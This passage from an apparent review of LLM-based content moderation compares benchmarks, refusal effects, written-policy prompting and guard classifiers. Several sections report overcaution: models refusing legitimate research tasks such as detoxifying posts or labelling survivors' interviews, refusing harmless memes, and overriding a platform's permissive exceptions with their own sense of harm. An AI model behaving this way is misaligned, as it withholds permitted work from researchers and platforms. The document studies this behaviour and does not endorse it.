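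These experiments also used requests to a chatbot and a general notion of harm. A platform could not use even a strong harmfulness signal to determine whether a post falls under an exception in its policy. A platform that uses a commercial model through the developer's service usually can't read the model's activations, so the only practical way to use the information in them is to ask the model for a verdict.

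### Aligned and "uncensored" models as classifiers

If refusal training distorted a model's judgment of posts, models with little of it might make better moderators. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) tested this by comparing models that have extensive safety training with "uncensored" models that have very little. The models classified explicit and implicit hate speech while adopting political personas.

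The aligned models reached what the paper calls a strict accuracy of 69.0%, against 64.1% for the uncensored ones. All the models struggled with irony, were overconfident, and performed unevenly across the groups that the hate speech targeted. The political personas influenced the aligned models less, which makes their verdicts more dependable. But if the same resistance extended to other instructions, the aligned models might not readily apply a platform's policy where it differs from their training.

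The size of the advantage is uncertain. Selvaganapathy and Nasim's 2025 preprint reported 78.7% for the aligned models, a gap of 14.6 percentage points. In the version published at ACL, a major conference on language technology, the gap was 4.9 points. The uncensored models' figure did not change, and neither abstract explains the revision. It could reflect a different selection of aligned models or, if only the aligned models declined to classify many posts, a different way of scoring those posts.

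The published version also interprets the results more cautiously. The preprint called safety alignment "a strong ideological anchor", while the published version says the results reflect "censorship-as-deployed" rather than safety alignment in isolation. Two deployed models can differ in size, training data and how well they follow instructions, any of which could affect how well they classify hate speech. An advantage for the aligned group therefore doesn't show that safety training caused it.

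### The same model with and without refusals

A better comparison uses two versions of one model, one that refuses and one that has lost its refusal behavior. Reblitz-Richardson compared such versions on a test of moral judgment. Losing refusals made almost no difference in OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, whose two versions judged 73% and 75% of cases correctly. In Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered accuracy from 75% to 60%, while random changes of a comparable kind left accuracy at about 75%.

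The two models' refusals may depend on different things. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of closely matched requests and copied activations from one to the other, first in full and then only the part that carries moral content. In OLMo, the moral part alone reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgment but only 24% of the effect on its refusals. In Llama, the figures were 79% and 85%. Llama's refusals thus seem to use much the same information as its judgments, which would explain why losing one damaged the other. The OLMo figures come from 42 pairs, too few to establish the gap firmly.

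In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) used the same design on larger models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They gave both versions of each model harmless prompts that look harmful, in six languages, and had another model choose the more helpful answer. On the hardest prompts, the versions with safety training lost mainly because they refused. On two easier sets, they refused hardly more often than their counterparts but still lost more often than their refusals could explain, mostly because their answers were less practical or less complete. The losses were generally greater in other languages than in English. Safety training can therefore affect responses that contain no refusal, so a moderation study that checked only for refusals could miss these effects.

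Neither experiment asked the models to moderate posts. To test moderation, researchers would need to give both versions the same posts and written policy, then compare their verdicts. The Llama result is a reason to doubt that a version without refusals would automatically moderate better.

### Which texts models decline to process

Refusals also get in the way when the task is legitimate. The nine models that Im and colleagues asked to rewrite hateful posts in clean language refused some subjects more than others. To measure this, they computed a ratio for each subject:

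bias ratio = (subject's share of refused texts) ÷ (subject's share of all texts)

Texts about nationality were overrepresented among refusals, with a ratio of 1.63. If 10% of all the texts concerned nationality, about 16% of the refused texts would. Religion (1.49) and political ideology (1.36) came next, while texts about gender and sex were underrepresented (0.81). The refusal rate was highest on HateXplain, a dataset that contains many explicit names for social groups. Only about a fifth of its refused texts contained swear words.

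Refused texts were also more toxic than average on nearly every comparison. The ratios don't adjust for toxicity, so some of the excess for nationality and religion could arise because the attacks on those groups were harsher. But toxicity can't fully explain the refusals. When Im and colleagues had English posts translated into Chinese, rewritten in Chinese and translated back, refusals fell from 11.8% to 1.1%, although the posts expressed the same hostility. The ratios also depend on a single model, Microsoft's Phi-4, which the researchers used both to identify refusals and to assign subjects.

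Models sometimes refuse to label texts as well as to rewrite them. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used language models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. On average, the models refused 44% of requests, often because a description was too graphic. Explicit language and African American English also triggered refusals, and one racial slur did so almost every time, even though the speakers weren't using it as an insult. The models also often refused passages about race and sexual activity, which were central topics of the original study.

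Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, asked GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, whether memes were hateful. Of 487 usable responses, 144 were refusals, which the researchers counted as verdicts of "hateful". Their results table is described as excluding refusals, but its counts add up to all 487 responses. In the table, the model flagged 217 memes, of which 113 were hateful. At most 113 of the 144 refusals could therefore have been for hateful memes, so at least 31 were for harmless ones, including a joke about India's evolution since independence.

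To find what triggered the refusals, Selvanayagam and Kurti sent each refused image again without its text. The model still refused 72 of the 144 images. They attributed the other 72 refusals to the text, but they never sent the text alone, so the combination of text and image could have caused them.

Newer models may decline much less often. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) used 3,000 comments from a hate speech corpus, 1,000 each from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Two of its models, Luna and Sonnet 5, returned a valid label for every comment. Qwen3-32B failed on 26, of which 15 came from Reddit, 11 from Twitter and none from YouTube. Some of these failures may have been formatting errors rather than refusals. Whatever their cause, they were unevenly spread, so comparing the platforms using only labeled comments would give slightly skewed results.

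### What missing labels do to accuracy

A classifier can look better than it is if the model refuses more often on posts that contain slurs, mention certain groups or are difficult to classify, because the remaining posts are then unrepresentative. Random refusals would only make the sample smaller.

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured this effect in a different labeling task. They asked models to infer voters' race from their names and checked the answers against what the voters had reported. Their measures apply equally well to moderation:

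total accuracy = coverage × accuracy on labeled cases

Claude Haiku 4.5's coverage, the share of voters it gave a usable label, was 50.5%. For most of the rest, it refused or answered "Unknown." It was right on 89.3% of the voters it labeled, the best result of any tool, but its accuracy across all voters was 45.1%, the worst. Much of its accuracy on the voters it labeled came from their names being easy. An older specialized program was right on 90.0% of those same voters.

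The missing labels also distorted the study's results. Haiku most often failed to label older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were younger on average than Black voters overall. Together with its labeling errors, this inflated the average age difference between White and Black voters from 4.3 years to 10.3. Some rewordings of the instructions made the models answer more often, but each of these also lowered accuracy on the cases they labeled. At least some of the refused names must therefore have been harder to classify.

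An invented example shows how much the treatment of missing labels can matter in moderation. A platform sends a model 10,000 posts, of which 300 break its policy. The model gives no label for 500 posts (5%), including 120 of the violations. Among the 9,500 posts it does label, it catches 144 of the 180 violations and wrongly flags 180 of the 9,320 harmless posts. Its scores then depend on what happens to the other 500:

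| Treatment of posts without a label | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 97.7% | 44% | 80% |
| Counted as errors | 92.8% | 44% | 48% |
| Counted as flags | 94.0% | 32% | 88% |

Dropping the unlabeled posts gives the highest accuracy. That estimate would be fair if the model had skipped posts at random, but then about 15 of the 500 would be violations, not 120. Counting them as errors represents a platform that leaves unlabeled posts up, where more than half of all violations escape. Precision doesn't change, because these posts add no flags. Counting them as flags catches the 120 violations but also takes down 380 harmless posts. Accuracy is a poor guide for comparing these methods, since a program that never flagged anything would score 97.0%.

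How a study handles refusals can also change which model appears best. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes this problem in bias tests that score the content of answers and so leave out refusals. All of its confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1, so only that model's score left out responses for this reason. A comparison of moderation models should therefore report each model's coverage and score all the models on the same posts.

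Human reviewers can also label the items a model declines to judge. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested whether models refuse harmful requests in English and Somali. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to judge 34 of the 800 responses, and a native Somali speaker labeled them by hand. Half of the 34 were Somali responses too unclear to count as either a refusal or compliance. In the invented example, if human reviewers judged all 500 unlabeled posts correctly, recall would be 88% and precision 59%. The reviewers would have to read more posts than the model had flagged, and nearly a quarter of the posts they read would be violations.

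## Chat models given a platform's written policy

A chat model that receives a platform's rules no longer has to guess what counts as a violation, so its errors are better evidence of how well it can moderate. The prompt usually has four parts: an instruction, the policy, the post and the labels that the model may give. With the invented rule about threats, it might look like this:

> Instruction: Decide whether the post breaks the policy. Use only the policy below.
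>
> Policy: Do not post a statement that someone will physically harm another person. Exception: users may quote a threat in order to report or condemn it.
>
> Post: "I will find you and break your legs."
>
> Allowed labels: violation; no violation; cannot tell without more context.

The quotation marks suggest that the user is repeating someone else's words, but nothing in the post reports or condemns the threat. The third label is the best answer, and a human moderator would then read the rest of the thread. If the prompt offered only the first two labels, the model would have to guess.

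### Bluesky's policy on real posts

ModerationBench (Majumdar et al., September 2026) tests this method on 4,000 real Bluesky posts, many with images. Two of the researchers read every post and decided whether it needed one of Bluesky's labels, such as "rude", "threat" or "porn". A third settled most of their disagreements. A post counts as a violation if it needs a label, even if Bluesky would not remove it. For example, Bluesky allows consensual adult content if it carries the right label.

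The posts come in four subsets of 1,000. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best on random posts among the twelve general-purpose models tested. With the full policy in its prompt, it scored as follows:

| Subset | How the researchers chose the posts | Violations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Sampled from all posts between March and December 2025 | 2.7% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
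| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labeled, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Near-moderated | Unlabeled posts that most resemble the moderated ones | 34.6% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Safe | Posts from verified news media, universities and similar bodies | 0% | No flags | No violations | Undefined |

The F1 of 0.92 on moderated posts is only slightly better than the 0.91 a program would score by flagging every post in that subset. The result on safe posts is also easy to achieve, since news organizations and universities rarely post anything close to a violation. The model did well on the near-moderated posts, which are a harder test. Bluesky had missed violations in more than a third of them.

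Random posts are the best guide to everyday moderation. On these, Gemma 4, an open model from Google, had an F1 of 0.52 and GPT-5.6 Terra had 0.41. Bluesky's own system had 0.22, and the guard classifier Llama Guard 4 had 0.14 when it used its own list of harms. GPT-5.6 found nearly as many violations as Gemini but wrongly flagged many more posts, which lowered its precision to 0.31.

Suppose a platform with Bluesky's base rate sent Gemini a million posts. About 27,000 would break the policy, and with a recall of 0.67 the model would catch about 18,000 of them. At a precision of 0.55, those 18,000 would make up only 55% of its flags:

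flags = 18,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 33,000

About 15,000 of the flags would therefore be wrong, and 9,000 violations would go undetected. GPT-5.6 would flag about 51,000 posts, 35,000 of them wrongly. Bluesky's system would flag about 3,000, all correctly if its precision remained perfect, and miss almost 24,000 violations.

Gemini would wrongly flag only 1.5% of the harmless posts. Human reviewers would find its flags useful, because they could read 33,000 posts instead of a million and find violations in more than half of them. But a platform that deleted every flagged post would delete many harmless ones. In a community where only 0.5% of posts broke the rules, the same error rates would reduce precision to 18%.

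These figures depend on very few violations. A base rate of 2.7% means 27 violating posts in the random subset, but the scoring seems to have used only 24. An appendix gives the rate as 2.4%, and GPT-5.6's recall of 0.58 matches 14 out of 24 but no whole number out of 27. If 24 is right, Gemini caught 16 violations, and the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 0.47 to 0.82. Gemma would also have caught 16 but wrongly flagged about nine more posts than Gemini, which would explain the entire difference in their F1 scores. Bluesky's system would have flagged only three posts, all correctly. The evidence that the models catch more violations than Bluesky's system is fairly strong, but the ranking among the models could easily change with another sample.

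The gold labels have weaknesses too. The researchers were not professional moderators, and they judged each post without its thread, which matters for a label like "rude". Their kappa of 0.81 partly reflects practice, since they had discussed 100 trial posts and written a shared codebook before they began. Two of them later compared the decisions of Gemma and Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, on posts where the models disagreed. Their kappa on which model had made the better decision was only 0.27.

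### What more detailed rules change

Majumdar and colleagues also varied how much of the policy the models received. The shortest version had only one-sentence definitions of the labels, 242 words in all. The others added the rationale, the detailed rules or both. The full version contained 177 rules by the researchers' count.

The detailed rules had the largest effect, roughly halving the share of posts that models flagged and raising F1 by up to 25%. The rationale had a less consistent effect, and for two models it increased flagging on random posts.

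The label "rude" shows why detail helps. Its short definition covers crude language "without constructive purpose", so a post that swears about a late train arguably breaks the rule. The detailed definition permits crude language that doesn't attack a person or group, and the benchmark's labelers had allowed such swearing from the start. A model given only the short definition was therefore scored partly on an exception it hadn't seen, and some of its wrong flags were reasonable readings of that definition. This makes the improvement more encouraging, because it suggests that models can use an exception when they are given one.

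Longer policies also slow the model only a little. Gemma processed about 61 posts with text and images per minute when given only the label definitions, and 49 when given the full policy.

However, Claude Sonnet reconstructed the detailed rules from the image categories documented by Hive, Bluesky's vendor. Hive doesn't cover the labels "rude", "threat" and "intolerant", which Bluesky's human moderators apply, so the researchers could add only short notes for them, informed by Bluesky's transparency report. As a result, the labels that require the most judgment had the least detailed rules. A model might do better with Bluesky's real rules, or it might struggle with exceptions that the reconstruction lacks.

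### Rules that change other rules

Most Bluesky posts turn on a single label, but longer policies contain rules that alter the effect of other rules. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested this with 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each conversation came with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the models had to list every rule that the chatbot had broken. A list counted as correct only if it matched the gold labels exactly:

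| Level | Rules in an average policy | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16, each independent of the others | 54.0% | 58.1% | 41.0% |
| 1 | 29, including exceptions and added conditions | 35.3% | 30.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 | 33, in invented terms that the prompt defines | 12.9% | 13.7% | 13.1% |

Requiring an exact match is a strict standard. In one conversation, the chatbot broke rules 1, 4, 5, 8, 11 and 13. GPT-5.5 found five of the six violations, but it missed rule 5 and wrongly listed rule 12, so its answer counted as a failure. The answer would have been good enough for a platform that only needs to know whether any rule was broken.

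Longer lists of rules also lower the scores. If a model judged each rule with 96% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get the whole list right in about 52% of cases at level 0, 31% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. GPT-5.5's scores are close to these figures at the first two levels, so longer lists could explain most of the drop between them. Its score at level 2 is 12.9%, far below 26%, which suggests that the unfamiliar terms made the task much harder.

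Handling many rules together is part of the difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 about one rule at a time and laid out the other rules that affected it, exact matches rose from 35% to 52% at level 1 but stayed at about 12% at level 2. A platform could use the same approach for a short policy, but with 29 rules it would need 29 model calls per item.

The error analysis is more useful to a moderator than the scores. At level 0, the most common cause of GPT-5.5's errors on rules that plainly allow or forbid something was matching words without checking the rule's scope, which accounted for 54% of the errors sampled. Rule 12 in the example above forbade the chatbot from suggesting that AI could earn co-authorship through the amount of text it wrote. The chatbot had said that "some might argue" for credit, then explained that most academic guidelines rule out AI authors. GPT-5.5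 attributed the view to the chatbot and marked the rule as broken. A moderator that made this mistake would flag posts that mention an opinion in order to reject it.

GPT-5.5 also overlooked qualifying words. One policy banned "exact" deadlines for deleting biometric data such as face scans. The chatbot suggested deleting the data "after the event, perhaps", and GPT-5.5 called this a violation. Overlooked qualifiers made up 58% of the sampled errors on rules that shared a conversation's topic but didn't apply to it.

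For most models, exceptions caused most of the errors at level 1. GPT-5.5 often applied an exception based on one matching phrase, even though other parts of the conversation ruled it out. In one case, an exception covered users who asked only about the ethics of balancing religious freedom against child welfare. The user asked about that but also asked for detailed criteria for identifying abuse, so the exception didn't apply.

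At level 2, which used invented terms, the model also confused conditions with the rules they modified. It listed a condition as a broken rule in 26% of cases, up from 2% at level 1.

SafePyramid has limits as a test of moderation. Its rules govern a chatbot's conduct rather than users' posts. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and decided the gold labels by majority vote. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with more than 90% of the labels, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test how well people would do at the task. A score of 13% could therefore partly reflect policies that nobody could apply perfectly. The scores also exclude refusals, which made up 7.9% of GPT-5.5's responses and 5.1% of Claude's.

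### Exceptions that depend on context

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, worked with material closer to a platform's. They took public policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok on nudity, dangerous behavior and graphic injury, and split them into 93 small rules. They then recorded 92 relations between pairs of rules, of four types:

- **Override:** an exception cancels a ban, as when a policy forbids footage of violence but allows it for raising awareness.
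- **Gating:** a rule applies only under a condition, such as when someone shares the footage to celebrate the violence.
- **Threshold:** one rule shifts the boundary set by another, for example by allowing an image behind a warning screen.
- **Independent:** both rules matter, but neither affects the other.

Models had to identify these relations from the policy text and the small rules. Gemini 3.1 did best, with an average F1 of 64.8 out of 100 across the types. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63.4 and GPT-5.4 scored 55.5, while human experts averaged 86.7. A model may therefore recognize blood in a picture but misread how the policy's rules on blood relate to each other.

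A second task tested whether models could use context. Lu and colleagues took combinations of image and text that could not be judged from the policy alone, specified an audience (general or children) and a purpose (none, medical, educational or public safety), and asked the model whether the content was now allowed. For example, a photograph of a deep wound might be acceptable in a first-aid lesson for adults but not on a children's channel.

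Experts judged every version of a case correctly in 84.2% of cases. The best model did so in 35.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 34.7%. When the stated purpose was medical, Claude got 45.6% of individual verdicts right and GPT-5.4 got 43.1%, both below the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers.

Several small open models classified most content as prohibited. InternVL3.5-8B was right on 99.5% of the prohibited content but only 22.4% of the allowed content, so testing it only on violations would make it look nearly perfect. The leading commercial models were more balanced. GPT-5.4 was right on 69% of the prohibited content and 59% of the allowed content.

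Models also had difficulty judging whether they had enough information to decide, which is the question behind the third label in the sample prompt. The best score was 64.5, from a small Qwen model, compared with 88.9 for experts. Simplifying the policy did not reliably help. When Lu and colleagues added the small rules and their relations to the prompt, score changes ranged from −3.8 to +5.5 points.

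The human scores came from only two experts and covered a subset of the cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude also helped sort the 2,166 cases during labeling. Experts reviewed every case where the two models' provisional labels differed, but audited only 300 of those where they agreed, so some cases that both models mislabeled could have been missed. Such errors are unlikely to explain a gap of almost 50 points on the context task.

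### Past decisions in place of rules

A platform can also guide a model with past decisions, much as a court follows precedent. In ModerationBench, the researchers replaced the detailed policy with ten posts for each of the nine labels that Bluesky had applied, along with ten harmless posts. The models kept the one-sentence definitions. They generally did best when the examples were typical of each label:

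| Model | F1 with the full written policy | F1 with typical past decisions | Cost for 4,000 posts, policy | Cost for 4,000 posts, past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.59 | $41 | $113 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.41 | 0.42 | $63 | $2,001 |

These models were about equally accurate with written rules and with past decisions, but using past decisions cost much more because every prompt included dozens of example posts, many with images. With past decisions instead of rules, Gemma's F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.47, and the Qwen models also did worse. Explicit examples led Google's filter to block more of the prompts, and Gemini gave no verdict on 11.4% of the moderated posts, compared with at most 0.7% with written rules.

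Using the most similar past decisions as examples made the models flag far too much. Across ten models, the share of harmless random posts that they flagged rose from 13.6% with typical examples to 28.7% with similar ones. "Rude" was the most common mistaken label.

The harmless examples may be the cause, since they all came from verified organizations. An irritable joke looks much more like a post that Bluesky labeled "rude" than like a university's press release, so the examples did little to show where rudeness begins. The researchers also judged 16% of the posts Bluesky had moderated to be harmless. If the examples were no more accurate, the models were learning from a fair number of mistakes.

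In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) went further and removed the chat model from the verdict. Their system, CaseLaw, comes from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. A specially trained model extracts the suspicious phrases, main claim and topic from a post. CaseLaw converts this summary into a list of numbers and finds the 16 past cases with the most similar lists. It then applies the most common label among the cases that are similar enough to the new post. If none are, the post goes to a human reviewer. Moderators change the policy by relabeling the affected cases, without changing the models.

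The main test used 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, with four levels of risk. The researchers then added exemptions to the policy, such as one for people expressing grief over a lost relationship, which changed the correct label of 10,000 posts. Average recall across the four levels fell from 84% to 83% for CaseLaw and from 50% to 46% for a medium-sized Qwen model prompted with the policy.

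This comparison favors CaseLaw. Its library of past cases received updated labels after the change, probably about 8,000 if the changes were evenly spread. Lu and colleagues gave the Qwen model policy information but don't say whether it included the new exemptions. If it didn't, the drop to 46% doesn't measure the model's ability to follow a revised rule. They also didn't test a leading commercial model on the same task.

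The larger gap, 84% against 50%, existed before the policy changed. The definitions of the four risk levels may explain it. A low-risk post is defined as "restrained in tone" and a medium-risk one as having "a clear antagonistic tendency", and it is hard to tell from those words alone where one level ends and the other begins. Thousands of labeled cases show where the platform's moderators drew the line.

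Collecting enough of those cases takes a lot of work. CaseLaw's average F1 was 64% with 1,000 past cases, and it took 40,000 to reach 84%. The library also needs a similar number of cases at each level. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the average F1 fell to 69%. Since violations are scarce, a platform would have to search for them or wait a long time for enough to accumulate. A written policy is much easier to start with and to amend, so precedents seem most worthwhile for subtle categories where a platform has already made many careful decisions.

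### Whether models apply the policy or their own sense of harm

A model could reach the right verdict without following the policy if it was trained to treat the same content as harmful. To see which rules the models relied on, Majumdar and colleagues asked them, after each verdict on the moderated posts, to quote the policy text behind it. Gemma never cited 50.3% of the 177 rules, and Qwen3.5, Gemini and GPT-5.6 each never cited about 47%.

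This is weak evidence that the models ignored the policy. Bluesky's guidelines cover subjects such as copyright, phishing and ban evasion, but the researchers chose the moderated posts for nine labels that have little to do with those subjects. A careful human moderator would have left many of the same rules uncited. The citations aren't good evidence that the models followed the policy either. Each model gave its verdict before it quoted the policy, so it may have found a rule to fit a decision it had reached some other way.

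Whether verdicts change with the policy is a more informative test. In ModerationBench, the detailed rules halved the number of flags. Gemma and Qwen3.5 gave the same verdict on 95% to 96% of random posts however much of the policy they received, but nearly all of those posts are harmless under any version. The verdicts changed on the other 4% to 5%, which is large compared with a base rate of 2.7%. The written policy therefore affected many of the verdicts that were in doubt.

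The other two benchmarks indicate where this influence weakens. In RuleSafe-VL, models often continued to ban alarming content after being given a purpose that made it acceptable. In SafePyramid, they did worst when invented terms made their existing notions of harm less useful, although those policies were also longer and harder to read. These results suggest that chat models apply a written policy to a useful degree but tend to fall back on their existing notions of harm. They are most dependable when the policy makes a familiar category more precise and least so when it permits something that looks dangerous.

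A more direct test would be to remove a rule from the prompt and check whether the model stops enforcing it, as some comparisons with guard classifiers do. For instance, deleting the exception for quoted threats would show whether the model still allows a post in which a victim quotes a threat they received.

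## Comparisons with dedicated guard classifiers

A chat model that reverts to its own standard of harm may not be the best tool for enforcing a platform's rules. The main alternative is a guard classifier. Most guards are built to screen conversations with chatbots, blocking harmful requests before the chatbot answers and harmful answers before the user sees them. They are usually smaller than the leading chat models and often much faster. But many guards are trained to apply a fixed list of harms, which may not match a platform's policy.

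### How a guard produces a verdict

To build a guard, a developer labels thousands of requests and responses as "safe" or "unsafe" under a taxonomy, a fixed list of kinds of harm. The developer then fine-tunes a chat model (continues its training) on these examples until it outputs the right label instead of a reply. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng et al., 2025) describes several such guards. Meta built Llama Guard 3 from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and a list of 14 kinds of harm. It outputs a label and, for unsafe content, a category, but no explanation. Ai2 built WildGuard and Google built ShieldGemma in a similar way. Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million labeled examples.

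A guard can also produce a score. Before a language model outputs a word, it assigns a probability to every word it could choose, and the score compares the two labels:

score = probability of "unsafe" ÷ (probability of "unsafe" + probability of "safe")

If a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.30, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.60 ÷ 0.90, or 0.67. A platform would flag the post at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) choose the threshold that gives the precision or recall they want on a separate set of labeled posts.

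Guard classifiers are trained on conversations with chatbots, so their labels can be wrong for posts. In one example from Li, Zeng and colleagues, a user says they don't understand why the chatbot believes the Nazis were morally right and asks for its reasoning. The gold label is "unsafe", under hate, which makes sense if the aim is to stop a chatbot from defending Nazism. On a forum, the same words could be a challenge to another user who had defended it, and few platforms would want to remove them.

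### Guards that take a policy as input

Some newer guards accept a written policy in the prompt. One is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It writes out its reasoning about the policy before giving a verdict. DynaGuard, an academic guard, was trained on conversations paired with lists of rules.

It is sometimes unclear which of the two kinds a guard belongs to. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) counts Qwen3Guard among the guards that accept a policy, while *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) says it needs retraining for new rules. Results from Li, Zeng and colleagues fit *LPG*'s description better. On a test with ten supplied categories, Qwen3Guard recognized 98.6% of the harmful prompts but never named the right category. It may have kept answering with its own categories, as Llama Guard 3 did.

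The main test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) is multi-policy accuracy. The model receives several policies at once and must give the correct verdict under every one. If a prompt contains policies on threats, hate speech and spam, and the model gets only two right, the answer counts as wrong.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
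|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 (thinking mode) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before guard training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| OpenAI's internal guard, Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

A score of 46.3% can reflect much higher accuracy on individual policies. If a prompt contained five policies and errors were independent, a model that judged each policy with 86% accuracy would get all five right about 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies each prompt contained. It also gives no sample size or margin of error for this test, so the three-point lead over GPT-5 could be chance. GPT-5 did slightly better on ToxicChat, a public set of questions that users asked a chatbot.

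The comparison with gpt-oss-120b is more informative because it is the same model before guard training. Guard training added 14 points to multi-policy accuracy but less than 3 points on each of the other tests. OpenAI wrote the policies for the multi-policy test, and if the training used similar ones, some of the 14-point gain may come from familiarity with how OpenAI writes rules.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training one may be worthwhile for complex risks. This fits the CaseLaw results, where thousands of past decisions showed the boundary between categories better than the categories' definitions did. But with gpt-oss-safeguard, a platform can change the rules without collecting new labels.

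The policy's length is also limited in practice. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the safety organization ROOST, recommends 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can give reasonable output with a policy of about 10,000. At a typical 0.75 words per token, Bluesky's policy would take about 4,000 tokens and Meta's about 35,000. OpenAI suggests compressing long policies, but a summary of Meta's rules would lose many of the exceptions, which make up much of the original. Splitting the policy into sections would preserve them but require more calls per post. OpenAI also found that when many short policies are combined in one prompt, each addition lowers accuracy slightly.

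### Guards on Bluesky posts

Majumdar and colleagues ran two guard models on the Bluesky posts in ModerationBench and compared each with the general-purpose model it came from. Llama Guard 4 has a fixed list of harms, so they tested it once with that list and once with Bluesky's full policy in its place. Mistral's Shieldstral is designed to accept a supplied policy.

| Model | Policy in the prompt | Precision on random posts | Recall on random posts | F1 on random posts | Safe posts flagged |
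|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 4.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 7.3% |
| Mistral base model | Bluesky's | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 1.6% |

Using its own taxonomy, Llama Guard flagged 15.3% of the safe posts from news organizations, universities and similar bodies, compared with 11.5% of random posts. It may have flagged posts for their topic, since news often mentions crimes, weapons and elections, which are all in the taxonomy. The taxonomy has no category for rudeness, one of Bluesky's labels, which would help explain why Llama Guard also missed so many violations.

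Giving Llama Guard the Bluesky policy reduced its false alarms, but it still performed much worse than Llama 4 Scout. The exact scores on the random posts are uncertain because only about two dozen of those posts were violations. Llama 4 Scout also did better on the near-moderated posts, roughly a third of which were violations, with an F1 of 0.76 compared with 0.58 for Llama Guard with Bluesky's policy.

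Fine-tuning may not explain all of the loss, because Meta also pruned Llama 4 Scout from 109 billion parameters to 12 billion to make Llama Guard 4. Shieldstral accepts a policy, but it still flagged 34% of the random posts, and only 7% of those flags were correct. Either general-purpose model would be more useful to a platform.

### Deleting and reordering the rules

A low score can't show whether a guard ignored the policy or misunderstood it. Li, Zhao and Xiao tested this more directly using DynaBench, a set of chatbot conversations that each come with about 14 rules on average. When a conversation broke a rule, they deleted that rule from the prompt and kept the others. This changes the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe", so a model that applies the policy should change its verdict too.

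Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, which is designed to apply supplied rules, did so in only 36%.

The comparison with the plain version of Qwen3-4B is uncertain because that model found few violations even with the full policy (F1 of 27%), and the paper doesn't say whether verdicts that were already "safe" count as changes. The reasoning version is a fairer comparison. Its F1 with the full policy was 55%, close to DynaGuard's 57%, so a difference in how many violations the two models found can't easily explain the gap between 82% and 36%.

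With the whole policy removed, DynaGuard's F1 fell below 6% because it labeled almost everything safe, so it was not simply flagging anything that looked harmful. When only the rule that a conversation broke was removed, it still flagged most of the conversations. It may have learned to look for the closest rule in the list, even when none applies. Some of these flags may also have been correct, if another rule covered the conversation and the dataset's labels didn't record it.

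On another dataset, Li, Zhao and Xiao changed the order of the rules, which should make no difference unless the policy gives some rules priority. DynaGuard's accuracy fell the most, from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B's fell from 75.6% to 72.8% without reasoning and barely changed with it. Still, DynaGuard gave the same verdict across orderings 87% of the time, compared with 80% for Qwen3-4B without reasoning.

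Li, Zhao and Xiao ran these tests to motivate their own guard, LPG, which they trained on rule lists that varied from one example to the next. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, LPG was 72.2% accurate and DynaGuard 71.8%. Varying the lists in training therefore helped little on this test.

### The same image under different policies

Images allow a stricter test, because a researcher can keep the image fixed and change only the policy. For example, a medical education policy might allow a photograph of a naked body that a family service's policy forbids. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built this way, PolicyShiftBench, which has 265 images and 2,000 image-policy pairs covering subjects such as nudity, violence, drugs and privacy.

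Their main measure, the policy-shift score, looks at pairs in which the image and the type of risk are the same but the correct verdict differs. A pair counts only if the model gets both verdicts right:

policy-shift score = pairs with both verdicts right ÷ all such pairs

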